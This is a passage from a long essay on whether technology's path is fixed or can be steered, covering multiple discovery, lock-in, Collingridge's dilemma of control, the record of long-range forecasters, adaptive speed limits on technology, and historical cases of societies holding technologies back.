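Chance accounts for pairs and triples quite well, though it predicts too few larger groups. It also leaves about 368 apples that nobody touches. If discovery resembles this, multiple discoveries can be common even while people miss more than a third of what they could have found. The comparison can't prove that this happens, because Merton's list is not a random sample and Price chose the numbers of men and apples himself. Even so, a long list of multiples is poor evidence that people make every invention as soon as they can.

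The number of untouched apples depends heavily on how many men are searching. It falls to about 135 with 2,000 men and rises to about 607 with 500. Likewise, a government that moves researchers between fields changes what they find and when.

The history of artificial intelligence can be used to support either view. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Drago answers that the industry grew out of decisions that the pursuit of profit did not require. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, when it could have kept it secret, and OpenAI began as a non-profit with donors who expected no return. He thinks these choices brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can check that estimate, but the two-year gap does not refute it, because the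 gap measures only the delay after the computing power became available.

### What isolated societies had in common

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the peoples of the Americas and Europe had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs and Spaniards both had irrigated fields, stone monuments, money, a hereditary nobility and tax collectors. Barnett and colleagues infer from these and other similarities that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

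Parts of the list are wrong or misleading. The Spaniards got zero from India by way of Arab mathematicians, so their use of it is not evidence that Europe invented it independently. In Mesoamerica, the early evidence for zero is mostly Mayan. The essay also describes the Aztecs as having a standing professional army, but most Aztec soldiers were commoners whom the state called up for a campaign. Farming would have been a better example, because people in several unconnected parts of the world took it up in the few thousand years after the last ice age.

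The essay includes the wheel among the inventions on which separate civilisations converged, but Drago points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys and not on carts. The usual explanation is that they had no large animals to pull carts. Drago replies that they could have used wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He may underrate the terrain, since Inca roads often climbed mountainsides in steps. A determinist can also accept much of this, because the essay claims only that societies converge when they face similar problems with similar resources. The missing carts are evidence against that claim only if the Aztecs would have gained much by building them.

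Lost technologies are harder to reconcile with the idea of a fixed path. In the second century BC, Greek craftsmen built a geared machine that predicted the positions of the sun and moon, and according to Drago nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. The Romans made exceptionally durable concrete, but later builders forgot how. The Incas governed an empire of millions without writing, keeping records on knotted cords.

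Matthijs Maas's *No True Scotland* examines the response that these societies do not count because they were not technological civilisations in the modern sense. This response is circular if a civilisation is defined as a society with roads, monuments and a standing army, because all civilisations would then have converged on those things by definition. A better version counts only societies on the way to the industrial revolution, on the grounds that capitalism supplies a steady pressure to innovate that earlier societies lacked. Maas replies that historians still disagree about what caused the industrial revolution. If the cause was accessible coal, most earlier choices of technology made little difference, but if it was the printing press, a different set of choices mattered. Until historians agree, nobody can tell which earlier paths would not have led to industrialisation.

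He adds that the surviving evidence is biased. In the second century AD, the Kushans built a wooden tower at least 400 feet tall near what is now Peshawar. Lightning repeatedly set it on fire, and eventually nothing remained. Archaeologists compare what did not burn, so stone building may look more universal than it was.

Maas makes a good case that historians should take this evidence into account, and it suggests that more arrangements are workable than the Mechanize essay allows. It is weaker evidence on whether rivals in constant contact can keep to different arrangements. The Aztec empire fell within about two years of Cortés's arrival. Smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies contributed much to the Spanish victory, but Spanish steel, horses and ships also helped, and the Aztecs had no time to develop their own.

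### Determinism at different scales

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe complains that scholars mostly use "determinist" as an insult. He separates the claims the word covers. A person can believe strongly that technology shapes society while doubting that it develops regardless of what anyone wants.

*Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technodeterminist, takes this position. It argues that how people produce things strongly affects how they live. For example, ploughing rewards physical strength much more than hoeing does, and societies that farmed with ploughs became more patriarchal. But the essay rejects the Mechanize view that technology's path is fixed. The two views are compatible, and together they make steering more important, because a society that cares how its descendants live has more reason to choose carefully among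 technologies that will shape them.

Other versions of the idea that technology follows a fixed path are weaker still. The historian Thomas Hughes wrote of "technological momentum". When an electricity grid is new, customers, engineers and politicians can easily influence its design. Later, when it has power stations, trained workers and companies with money at stake, the grid influences them more than the reverse. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued that some technologies fit some political arrangements better than others. A state that owns nuclear bombs needs a strict chain of command over them, however democratic it is otherwise. Neither Hughes nor Winner implies that the grid or the bomb had to exist.

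Dafoe also argues that determinists and their critics can both be right if they look at different scales. The critics, known as constructivists, hold that social groups decide what a technology becomes, and they have usually studied single inventions closely. In a well-known study of the bicycle, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker describe how athletic young men in the 1870s liked a high front wheel because it was fast and a little dangerous, while women and older riders wanted a bicycle they would not fall off. The low bicycle won only after air-filled tyres, first sold as a cure for vibration, turned out to make it faster as well. The outcome within those two decades depended on who the riders were and what they cared about, but it is hard to imagine that, over two centuries, an industrial country with decent roads would have no cheap personal vehicle.

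Barnett and colleagues compare technology to the eye, which evolved into much the same camera-like form in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives. The comparison is apt but only partly supports their argument, because the two kinds of eye differ in a way that affects what the animal sees. In vertebrates the nerve fibres run in front of the retina and leave a blind spot where they pass through it, while in octopuses they run behind the retina and leave no blind spot.

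Dangers often depend on differences of this size. Someone could correctly forecast that industrial societies will build nuclear reactors without being able to predict whether the reactors can melt down or whether their fuel is easy to turn into bombs.

### Competition between societies

Dafoe suggests that a mechanism he calls military-economic adaptationism could make technology's path predictable on the large scale. Societies try different tools and institutions for all sorts of reasons, and some of those tools and institutions bring wealth or military strength. Societies that have them grow or conquer their neighbours, while the others copy them, shrink or disappear. Eventually, the technologies in use are mostly the ones that helped their users compete, even if hardly anyone would have chosen them for another reason.

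Japan shows how abruptly external pressure can lead a country to modernise. Its Tokugawa rulers restricted foreign contact for two centuries and faced little such pressure during that time. American warships arrived in 1853, and within twenty years Japan had new rulers, its first railway and a conscript army.

The mechanism belongs to a more general theory, which Dafoe calls sociotechnical selectionism, in which people produce many variants and something selects among them. The result looks determined when war and trade drive the selection, and socially constructed when the tastes of cyclists do. Judging whether a particular technology can be steered therefore requires knowing how much of the selection comes from war and trade, and how fast it happens.

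A country that gives up a useful technology may fall behind its rivals only slowly. Suppose the technology would have raised its growth rate from 1% to 2% a year. After 20 years its economy is about 18% smaller than that of an otherwise identical rival that adopted the technology, and after a century the rival's economy is 2.7 times as large. The country would have decades to change its mind or persuade the rival to give up the technology too, whereas it might have only months if the technology were a decisive weapon.

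*Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe, extends the reasoning to the internal structure of states. Governments with no authority above them compete for security, and technology affects which kinds of internal organisation make a state strong. Napoleon crushed Prussia's army in 1806, for example, and within a year the king had decreed an end to serfdom as part of a programme to build a stronger state. That reform increased freedom, but the same pressure would favour oppression if some future technology made an oppressive state stronger than a free one.

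Other political scientists think rivalry mattered less. They argue that rulers centralised their states mainly because better transport and communications made it easier to govern distant provinces directly, and that foreign competition hastened the change only where rulers already had reasons to want it. If they are right, technology still has a large influence, but a treaty that reduced rivalry between states would change the outcome less.

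Jan Kulveit, whose work on gradual disempowerment also stresses competition, objects that the Mechanize founders treat humanity's present lack of coordination as permanent. He grants that humanity is not very coordinated now, but he sees a trend towards more deliberate action on larger scales, and a civilisation that could act deliberately could choose its technologies. The trend is debatable, because states have created many international bodies since 1945 but the number of independent states has also more than tripled. Kulveit himself expects a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build technology that leaves humans powerless. His reply is still a good answer to the claim that choice is impossible, because adaptationism describes what happens among rivals who cannot make binding agreements, and whether they can is partly up to them.

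### What the completion conjecture leaves open

Bostrom's technology completion conjecture is more careful than the claim in the Mechanize essay. It holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...". The conjecture could be false, because some capability might be physically possible but too hard for people ever to develop, however long they try.

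The conjecture is about capabilities, such as travelling between continents in a day, and a society can obtain the same capability through many different technologies. It also contains no date, so it is equally true whether people cure ageing in 2060 or in 2960.

The order in which technologies arrive is not fixed either, and for dangerous technologies it may matter most. Suppose people invent both a way to make a deadly virus and a vaccine that stops it. If the virus becomes possible in 2040 and the vaccine in 2050, with a 1% chance each year in between that someone causes a catastrophe, the total risk over the decade is nearly 10%. If the vaccine comes first, the risk is close to zero. Either way, people have both capabilities by 2050, so the conjecture holds.

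The conjecture also doesn't cover what people do with a capability once they have it. The United States and the Soviet Union gained the ability to destroy each other's cities but never used it. Bostrom discusses the conjecture in *Superintelligence* (2014) and recommends differential technology development in the same book. He correctly saw the two as consistent.

*Water Above the Ocean* gives a political example of how a likely outcome can come about in very different ways. Britain was probably going to lose its empire whatever anyone did. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, but when India became independent in 1947, partition displaced millions of people, and hundreds of thousands died.

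Barnett and colleagues accept that societies may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They add to the conjecture the claim that technologies arrive in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way, but most of their evidence doesn't bear on that claim. For example, when two men invent the same process in the same year, we learn little about what would have happened if both had worked on something else.

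Drago objects that the Mechanize position is unfalsifiable. If a society goes without a technology, a determinist can say that the technology was not decisive, or that the society will adopt it later. Mechanize treats human cloning roughly this way, arguing that it would take many decades to bring any competitive advantage. That explanation may well be right, but to make the theory testable, determinists would have to list in advance which technologies offer a decisive advantage and by when they expect societies to adopt them.

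### How an early lead can fix the winner

Chance can also determine which of several competing technologies prevails. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, because manufacturers learn to make them better, mechanics learn to repair them and other firms sell compatible products. Arthur calls this increasing returns to adoption.

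Suppose buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B. Each buyer values the preferred technology at 10 and the other at 7, and each previous buyer of a technology makes it worth 2 more.

Suppose the first buyer chooses A. If the second prefers B, she compares 10 for B with 7 + 2 = 9 for A. She buys B, and the two are level again. But if the first two buyers both happen to prefer A, then a third who prefers B compares 10 for B with 7 + 4 = 11 for A, and he buys A. So does everyone after him, whatever they prefer. In general, buyers abandon their own favourite once

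lead in number of buyers × value added by each buyer > strength of preference,

which here means a lead of two. There is a 50% chance that the first two buyers agree and settle the matter. Otherwise the technologies are level and the next pair of buyers may settle it. The chance that the contest is still open after ten buyers is only 1 in 32. Either technology is equally likely to win, and someone who knew everything about both of them could not have predicted which.

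The winner can also be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, all the buyers are alike. Technology A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 with each purchase, while technology B is worth 4 and gains 3. The first buyer sensibly chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever buys B. After ten purchases, A is worth 20 to the next buyer. If those ten people had bought B instead, B would be worth 34.

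A government that foresaw this could change the outcome cheaply. It would have to pay the first buyer a little more than 6 to choose B, the second a little more than 3, and the third a token amount, or 7 + 4 + 1 = 12 in whole units. The fourth buyer would choose B without a subsidy. If the government waited until ten people had bought A, it would have to subsidise six buyers, at a total cost of 57. Economists use the term "lock-in" when an early choice has become expensive to reverse.

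The best-known supposed case is the typewriter keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that the QWERTY layout survived because typists learned it on early machines and employers then bought machines to suit the typists. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which the gains from switching to it repaid the cost of retraining typists within about ten days.

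In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found that the Navy's study was badly designed and that Dvorak, who stood to profit from his keyboard, had probably been involved in it. In a 1956 government trial, typists retrained on Dvorak's layout did no better than QWERTY typists who received extra practice. If QWERTY is about as good as its rival, people lose little by continuing to use it.

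Liebowitz and Margolis argue more broadly that history can determine which technology wins without the winner being a bad one. When a much better alternative exists, somebody can usually make money by promoting it. In the example above, the owner of B could pay the 12 units himself and recover them from later buyers. They doubt that people have often stayed with a worse technology when they knew of a better one and could have switched at reasonable cost.

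This is a serious challenge to Arthur's followers when the buyers themselves bear the consequences, as typists do. It is much less reassuring about dangerous technology. If A and B serve their buyers equally well but A poisons the neighbours, an owner of B cannot charge the neighbours for clean air. Nobody then has a commercial reason to pay the early subsidy, so the market can settle on A even if no buyer makes a mistake.

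Nuclear power may be a case in which an early choice shaped the technology that followed. The economic historian Robin Cowan traced the dominance of light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, to the US Navy's choice of that design for submarines in the 1950s. The Navy wanted a compact engine and had little reason to consider what kind of reactor would suit a power station near a city. Manufacturers gained experience with the design, and its rivals never caught up. Engineers still disagree about whether any rival would have been better or safer for civilian use.

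### Which kinds of determinism would defeat steering

There is only poor evidence that technologies arrive in the same order and form whatever people do, which would make steering pointless if it were true. The histories of jet engines and reactors show that a few officials can affect when a technology arrives or what form it takes, and Arthur's model shows why the effects of such decisions can last.

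Competition can also make steering impossible, but only when a technology gives a large and quick advantage, it has no good substitute, and rivals cannot agree to hold back. If any of these conditions is missing, competition makes steering harder and may limit how long it lasts. Some military technologies probably meet all three conditions, but most technologies do not, and rivals who cannot agree now may be able to later.

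If the completion conjecture is true, no one can permanently prevent an important capability from being developed while research continues. If that capability is one of Bostrom's black balls, delay would help only if people used the time to build defences or institutions that could survive the invention. For less extreme dangers, a society may need only to control the timing, order and use of technologies.

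Momentum and lock-in limit steering by making it more expensive over time. In the subsidy example, a government pays 12 units if it acts before the first purchase and 57 if it waits for ten purchases. But before the first purchase nobody has used either technology, so officials would have to choose without having seen how either affects the neighbours.

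## Whether harms can be foreseen in time to act

David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at Aston University, generalized this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow". Genus and Stirling say in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on innovation policy cite this "dilemma of control" far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument. If both halves of the dilemma held for every technology, attempts at steering would always come too early or too late.

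Many harms are hard to foresee early because they depend on scale. The first thousand cars in Los Angeles, for example, produced no smog that anyone could have studied. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, a new technology's effects become evident only as people build it into products, deploy it widely and reorganise their lives around it.

### How a technology becomes entrenched

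Collingridge uses electricity supply to explain how control gets harder even when everyone involved is sensible. Planners have to order large power stations years before anyone needs them. They fear blackouts more than idle power stations, so they assume high growth in demand.

Suppose electricity planners think demand in ten years is equally likely to be 40, 50 or 60 gigawatts, and each gigawatt of shortage costs four times as much as a gigawatt of idle plant. If one unit is the cost of an idle gigawatt, building 50 gigawatts has an expected cost of (10 + 0 + 40) ÷ 3, or about 17 units. Building 60 has an expected cost of (20 + 10 + 0) ÷ 3, or 10 units. So the planners build 60, although their average forecast is 50. With spare capacity, the industry may then cut prices or promote electric heating, and consumers may use more electricity. If demand rises towards 60 as a result, the decision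 to build 60 looks correct, and the planners use the same method next time.

Collingridge called this the "hedging circle", and it depends on the kind of power station. If the planners could add small plants within two years, or pay for insulation, they could wait to see how demand developed, and underestimating it would no longer risk blackouts.

Thomas Hughes's idea of technological momentum adds the people who work with a technology to this account. He set it out in a 1969 study of the German chemical industry. BASF had learned to make ammonia for fertilisers and explosives by the Haber-Bosch process, which combines hydrogen with nitrogen at very high pressure. After the First World War it had plants, specialists and experience that suited other high-pressure chemistry. Its engineers used high pressure to make methanol from 1923 and, as part of the conglomerate IG Farben, to make petrol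 from coal from 1927. When the price of oil collapsed, the synthetic petrol could not compete. In December 1933 IG Farben signed an agreement in which the Nazi government guaranteed it a price and a market. Hughes thought technological momentum had helped push the company into the deal.

No one at BASF in 1913 had chosen to make fuel for a dictatorship, but skilled people look for new uses for their skills, and owners try to recover what they have spent. Rafols, van Zwanenberg and colleagues (2009), in *The missing link in nanomaterials governance*, add that institutional commitments, routines and users' habits also hold a technology in place.

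Societies can sometimes abandon an entrenched technology. Oil companies had sold leaded petrol worldwide for decades when governments began to phase it out in the 1970s. Leaded petrol is also an exception to the first half of the dilemma. People had known since Roman times that lead damages the nerves, and Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that many experts warned about the health effects at a one-day US hearing in 1925, when the fuel was just reaching the market.

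Collingridge argued that such delays can occur when a few experts come to dominate a field and nobody with comparable standing checks their work. Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, also advised the lead industry, and his findings resulted in a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

### What nobody can know in advance

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict, even in principle, the part of history that depends on new knowledge. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, he reasoned, but nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it.

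Harms, like inventions, can be hard to predict. Los Angeles was full of cars before the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit worked out, around 1950, that sunlight was turning exhaust and refinery fumes into smog. Until then, even a conscientious official could not have known what to regulate.

Even if the argument is correct, a good deal of foresight is still possible. Popper accepted predictions of the form "if people do this, that will follow", and most warnings about an existing technology take that form. People can also anticipate a capability without knowing how to achieve it. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, two decades before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. However, Wells's readers had no way to distinguish this guess from his wrong ones.

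Robert Merton listed five causes of unforeseen consequences in his 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. People may not know the relevant facts. They may make errors, typically by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want an immediate result so much that they ignore later effects. Their basic values may require an action regardless of its consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. Merton's example was Marx's prediction that wealth would become more concentrated and workers more miserable, which encouraged workers to organise and so helped to slow the process.

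Better research would help with ignorance and error but would do little about the desire for quick results, which seems to explain the sale of leaded petrol after 1925 better than ignorance does. Merton's last cause makes it harder to judge forecasters by their record, because a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster will later look like a false alarm. A critic who counts failed predictions of doom may therefore be including some cases in which steering worked.

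### How well forecasters have done

Most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) instead searched for studies that had scored large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned a new one. He did this for Open Philanthropy, which makes grants whose effects may take decades to appear. His main finding was that it is hard to learn much from any of these studies.

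Many of the old forecasts are too vague to score, such as one from 1964 that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so readers cannot tell whether a wrong forecast was made with confidence or as a long shot. Without a simple forecasting method for comparison, readers also cannot tell how hard the questions were, and a forecaster can build a good record from easy predictions, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion. Some precise forecasts were close. In 1972, carbon dioxide was forecast to reach 380 parts per million in 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. But carbon dioxide was already on a steady trend, and new technologies often have no trend to extend.

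The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Each group estimated the chance that each of 21 possible nuclear powers would declare and test a nuclear weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, after the last of them fell due in 2022.

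Each forecast received a Brier score,

(probability given − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Few countries acquire nuclear weapons, so a forecaster who always predicted no change would have averaged about 0.08 on the nuclear questions. Specialists in proliferation averaged 0.034, and everyone else 0.057. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, which is no real difference. Errors also grew two and a half times as fast with the length of the forecast on border questions as they did on nuclear ones.

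The nuclear result is encouraging, because a government that wants to stop a weapon from spreading needs to know who is likely to seek it. But only India, Pakistan and North Korea obtained the bomb, so a different decision by one government would have changed the scores noticeably. The specialists' lead grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also obtained the bomb, and disappeared when they assumed a nuclear war had occurred. They had also chosen slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. And the bomb was over 40 years old in 1988, so these scores don't measure how well people foresee inventions.

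A more direct test of technological foresight comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which supplied Clancy's estimates of pandemic risk. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these with what the 169 specialists and superforecasters had expected. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what then happened:

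| What AI systems achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four failures count less against the forecasters than four independent ones would, because all four outcomes reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. But the forecasters were predicting only about three years ahead, for a technology that already existed.

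Specialists and superforecasters made the opposite mistake about clean energy, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the specialists had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, a sixtieth of the specialists' median forecast. Officials therefore cannot correct for expert error by assuming that technologies will always arrive earlier than experts predict, or always later.

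Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these short-term questions and their views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. This weakens Clancy's case for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, but it doesn't strengthen the case for the specialists' higher estimates.

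### Decisions that are cheap to correct

Collingridge argued that people who cannot foresee their mistakes can still favour decisions whose mistakes they will discover quickly and can correct cheaply. He called the cost of applying a remedy the "control cost". It tends to be high for technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital requirements and specialised infrastructure, and he found these features in tower blocks, nuclear power stations, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

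Flexibility usually costs something. Suppose one large power station costs 100, while ten small ones with the same total output cost 12 each, or 120 altogether. If the project turns out to be a mistake, the builder of small stations finds out after three of them and stops, having spent 36. The builder of the large station has spent all 100. The small stations are the cheaper choice on average when

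36 × chance of a mistake + 120 × chance of no mistake < 100,

which holds if the chance of a mistake exceeds about 24%. Nobody has to know what the mistake will be.

A company under competitive pressure may not be able to pay the extra 20%. Collingridge recognised this, and thought that competition also narrows people's imagination, because rivals who expect the same future try to reach it faster and stop exploring alternatives. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge also wanted the people whom a technology affects to have a say in it, but did not explain how to identify them beforehand or how they would gain any influence over firms and ministries.

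The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had less faith in foresight than Collingridge did. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he compared anticipation, which tries to prevent dangers before they occur, with resilience, the capacity to cope with them afterwards and learn. He objected to rules that forbid people to try anything until it has been proved safe, because people find out what is safe by trying things. He also argued that money spent guarding against an imagined danger is unavailable when a different one arrives, whereas wealth and general knowledge help with nearly all dangers. He accepted anticipation where people know that a danger is likely and know what to do about it.

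Aviation supports his view. Investigators find out why an airliner crashed, manufacturers and airlines change their practice, and flying becomes safer. This works because each crash is small relative to the industry, everyone notices it at once, and investigators can usually trace the cause. Many harms appear more slowly and are harder to trace. If a product's number of users doubles every two years and the harm takes ten years to appear, the product will have 32 times as many users when the first ones fall ill as it had at the start.

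Trial and error fails when a single error is irreversible and large enough. The philosopher Robert Goodin had made this objection in a 1980 article on nuclear power. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere could not have learned from a failed test, so they relied on calculation, which is a form of anticipation. Wildavsky's advice suits most technologies, but not the few extreme dangers on which the argument for steering depends. His warning about cost still applies to those dangers, because people can imagine more catastrophes than they can prepare for. A sensible compromise is to require a plausible mechanism for a catastrophe before spending heavily to prevent it.

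### Learning about a technology earlier

Other researchers look for ways to learn about harms while a technology is still easy to control. In a chapter for the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries, Winickoff and Pfotenhauer recommend that governments involve the public in setting research priorities and build social values into technical standards. They also recommend test beds, which are small-scale trials of a technology under real conditions. For example, a city that lets driverless buses run on two streets will hear about accidents and complaints before it buys a fleet.

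The chapter includes a short account by David Guston of "anticipatory governance", an approach he helped to develop. It requires three capacities: foresight, cooperation between disciplines, and public engagement. Guston uses "foresight" to mean asking which futures are plausible and which of those people want, so that they can act on the answer now. Popper's argument therefore does not apply to this kind of foresight. Guston admits that his approach does not resolve Collingridge's dilemma, but calls it the best hope of living within that dilemma. Even this modest claim needs evidence that such exercises change what companies build. Genus and Stirling report a common criticism that public engagement has stayed at the margins while others make the important commitments elsewhere.

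Some technologies are also hard to steer from the laboratory because nobody there decides how they will be used. Rafols and colleagues studied manufactured nanomaterials, which companies buy as ingredients for other products. Saif Haque, a London chemist, was studying tiny crystals of titanium dioxide for use in solar cells, and that work led him to sensors for airport security and displays for consumer electronics. Self-cleaning windows and tiles also use titanium dioxide particles. A chemical company sells the particles to a glassmaker, who sells to a builder, and a householder may eventually drill into the finished product. A panel of citizens meeting at the start of Haque's research could hardly have discussed all these uses and everyone who would handle the material.

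Rafols and colleagues think early steering is more promising for technologies such as fuel cells, which have a definite purpose and relatively few manufacturers. For nanomaterials, they would add policies close to the final user, such as public purchases of renewable energy or new rules for housing. If a government buys solar power on a large scale, chemists have a reason to work on solar cells but can still choose the material, as they can under a carbon tax.

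### A speed limit for technology

Test beds and delays are both ways to learn before committing. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, analyse the choice between learning by doing, which means scaling a technology up and observing the result, and learning by waiting, which means holding its scale fixed while research and experience accumulate. Learning by doing risks irreversible harm, while waiting postpones the technology's benefits.

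Take a technology that has a 70% chance of being good. At full scale it brings society 10 a year if it is good and costs 20 a year if it is bad, and a smaller scale reduces both figures in proportion. Once people have scaled it up, they cannot scale it down. The firm that owns it receives all the gains but bears only a quarter of the harm. These are the expected totals over two years, if either a trial at one-tenth scale or a year of waiting would reveal the truth:

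| First year | Second year | Society | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scale | Full scale | 2 | 11 |
| One-tenth scale | Full scale if good, one-tenth if bad | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Nothing | Full scale if good, nothing if bad | 7 | 7 |

Immediate deployment has a positive expected value for society, but waiting is worth 5 more. This difference is the option value of delay, which comes from being able to reject the technology after learning more. It disappears if society learns nothing by waiting, because society then faces the same gamble a year later with only one year of benefits left. In that case, the small trial is best. The firm prefers immediate full-scale deployment whether or not society would learn anything by waiting.

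Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale at each date. The firm pays nothing below the cap and faces a prohibitive penalty above it. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology directly, given what it knows at the time, and raises the cap if the news is good. In the example, where only a trial would be informative, the cap is one-tenth of full scale in the first year. It then rises to full scale if the news is good and otherwise stays at one-tenth.

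Under their first theorem, if a regulator does not know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants, no tax, subsidy or fixed ceiling guarantees society more in the worst case than the adaptive limit does. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator cannot do better than its own preferred path, which the limit allows exactly. If the firm knows more, it may choose to go slower. Because the firm is keener on expansion than society is, any news bad enough to hold it back is also a reason for society to want caution.

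The second theorem concerns credibility, which matters because a firm that expects the regulator to change its mind will behave differently from the start. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive limit is the only policy that provides the first theorem's guarantee against both kinds of ignorance and that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. The policy therefore works even if the regulator makes no binding promise to keep it.

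Both results hold only if the firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is biased towards risk. A vaccine maker that collects a small part of the benefit but pays full compensation for every injury is biased towards caution, and a cap would not speed it up. The model also assumes that scaling up is irreversible, that there is only one firm, and that the regulator can observe its scale and enforce the cap. A competitor abroad could make the last two assumptions false. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them.

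A regulator also needs an initial estimate of the danger. In the example, full deployment becomes the best choice once the chance that the technology is good exceeds 80%. An official should therefore hold the firm back if they put that chance at 75%, but let it go ahead if they put it at 85%. The results of the 2022 tournament suggest that forecasters could not reliably distinguish between those two probabilities.

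## When societies have held a technology back

A speed limit for technology is useful only if people obey it. Austria has gone without a technology worth having at least once, though many writers doubt that societies can. It had finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, when the government asked voters in November 1978 whether to start it. Just over half said no, and the station has never run.

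The vote is an example of restraint, a decision not to develop or deploy a technology when doing so was possible. A technology can also be missing or late for other reasons. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas points out that weavers worked for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle was introduced in 1733. Nobody had decided against the shuttle, so the delay was not restraint. The United States worked on a nuclear-powered bomber for about fifteen years and cancelled it in 1961. A crash would have scattered radioactive material, but the reactor was also very heavy and long-range missiles could do the same job, so cost alone might explain the decision. Other technologies stay rare because few people want them.

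The test for each case is whether the technology would have spread without the restriction. Nobody can observe this directly, but the answer is sometimes fairly clear. Austria easily passes the test because its Zwentendorf nuclear plant was ready to start. Changes after a restriction ends also provide evidence. Climate scientists long avoided research into cooling the planet artificially. Korzekwa (2023) reports in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years after the editor of a major climate journal broke this taboo. The taboo had evidently held back research, though the increase in papers doesn't show whether it also held back deployment.

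### A list of 160 candidates

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint and abandonment from the public record. He rated each one subjectively on how strong the restraint was and how far the case applies to advanced AI. In comments on an online forum, he called the list preliminary and said many of the cases needed much more investigation.

Maas finds very mixed reasons for holding technologies back. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network. In other cases, officials thought that a technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. Maas finds genuine concern about risks, treaty commitments, reputation or public pressure in only a few cases.

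Many of Maas's examples of societies holding a technology back were arguably technical or commercial failures. Maas says that American drivers abandoned electric cars in the early twentieth century because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring. But petrol also holds hundreds of times as much energy per kilogram as the lead batteries of the time, which was enough reason to prefer it for long drives. He also lists Project West Ford, in which the US military put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The military gave up the idea only after a successful trial in 1963, when communications satellites were about to make it unnecessary. The 250-year firearms ban that he attributes to Japan's Tokugawa rulers was closer to strict regulation during a long peace, since villagers kept guns to protect their crops from animals.

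Maas recognises that motives are hard to establish, but he thinks people also overlook real cases of restraint. When a state gives up a weapon because of its risks, later observers tend to assume that the weapon would never have worked. Most weapons that nobody built are also far less well known than those that exist.

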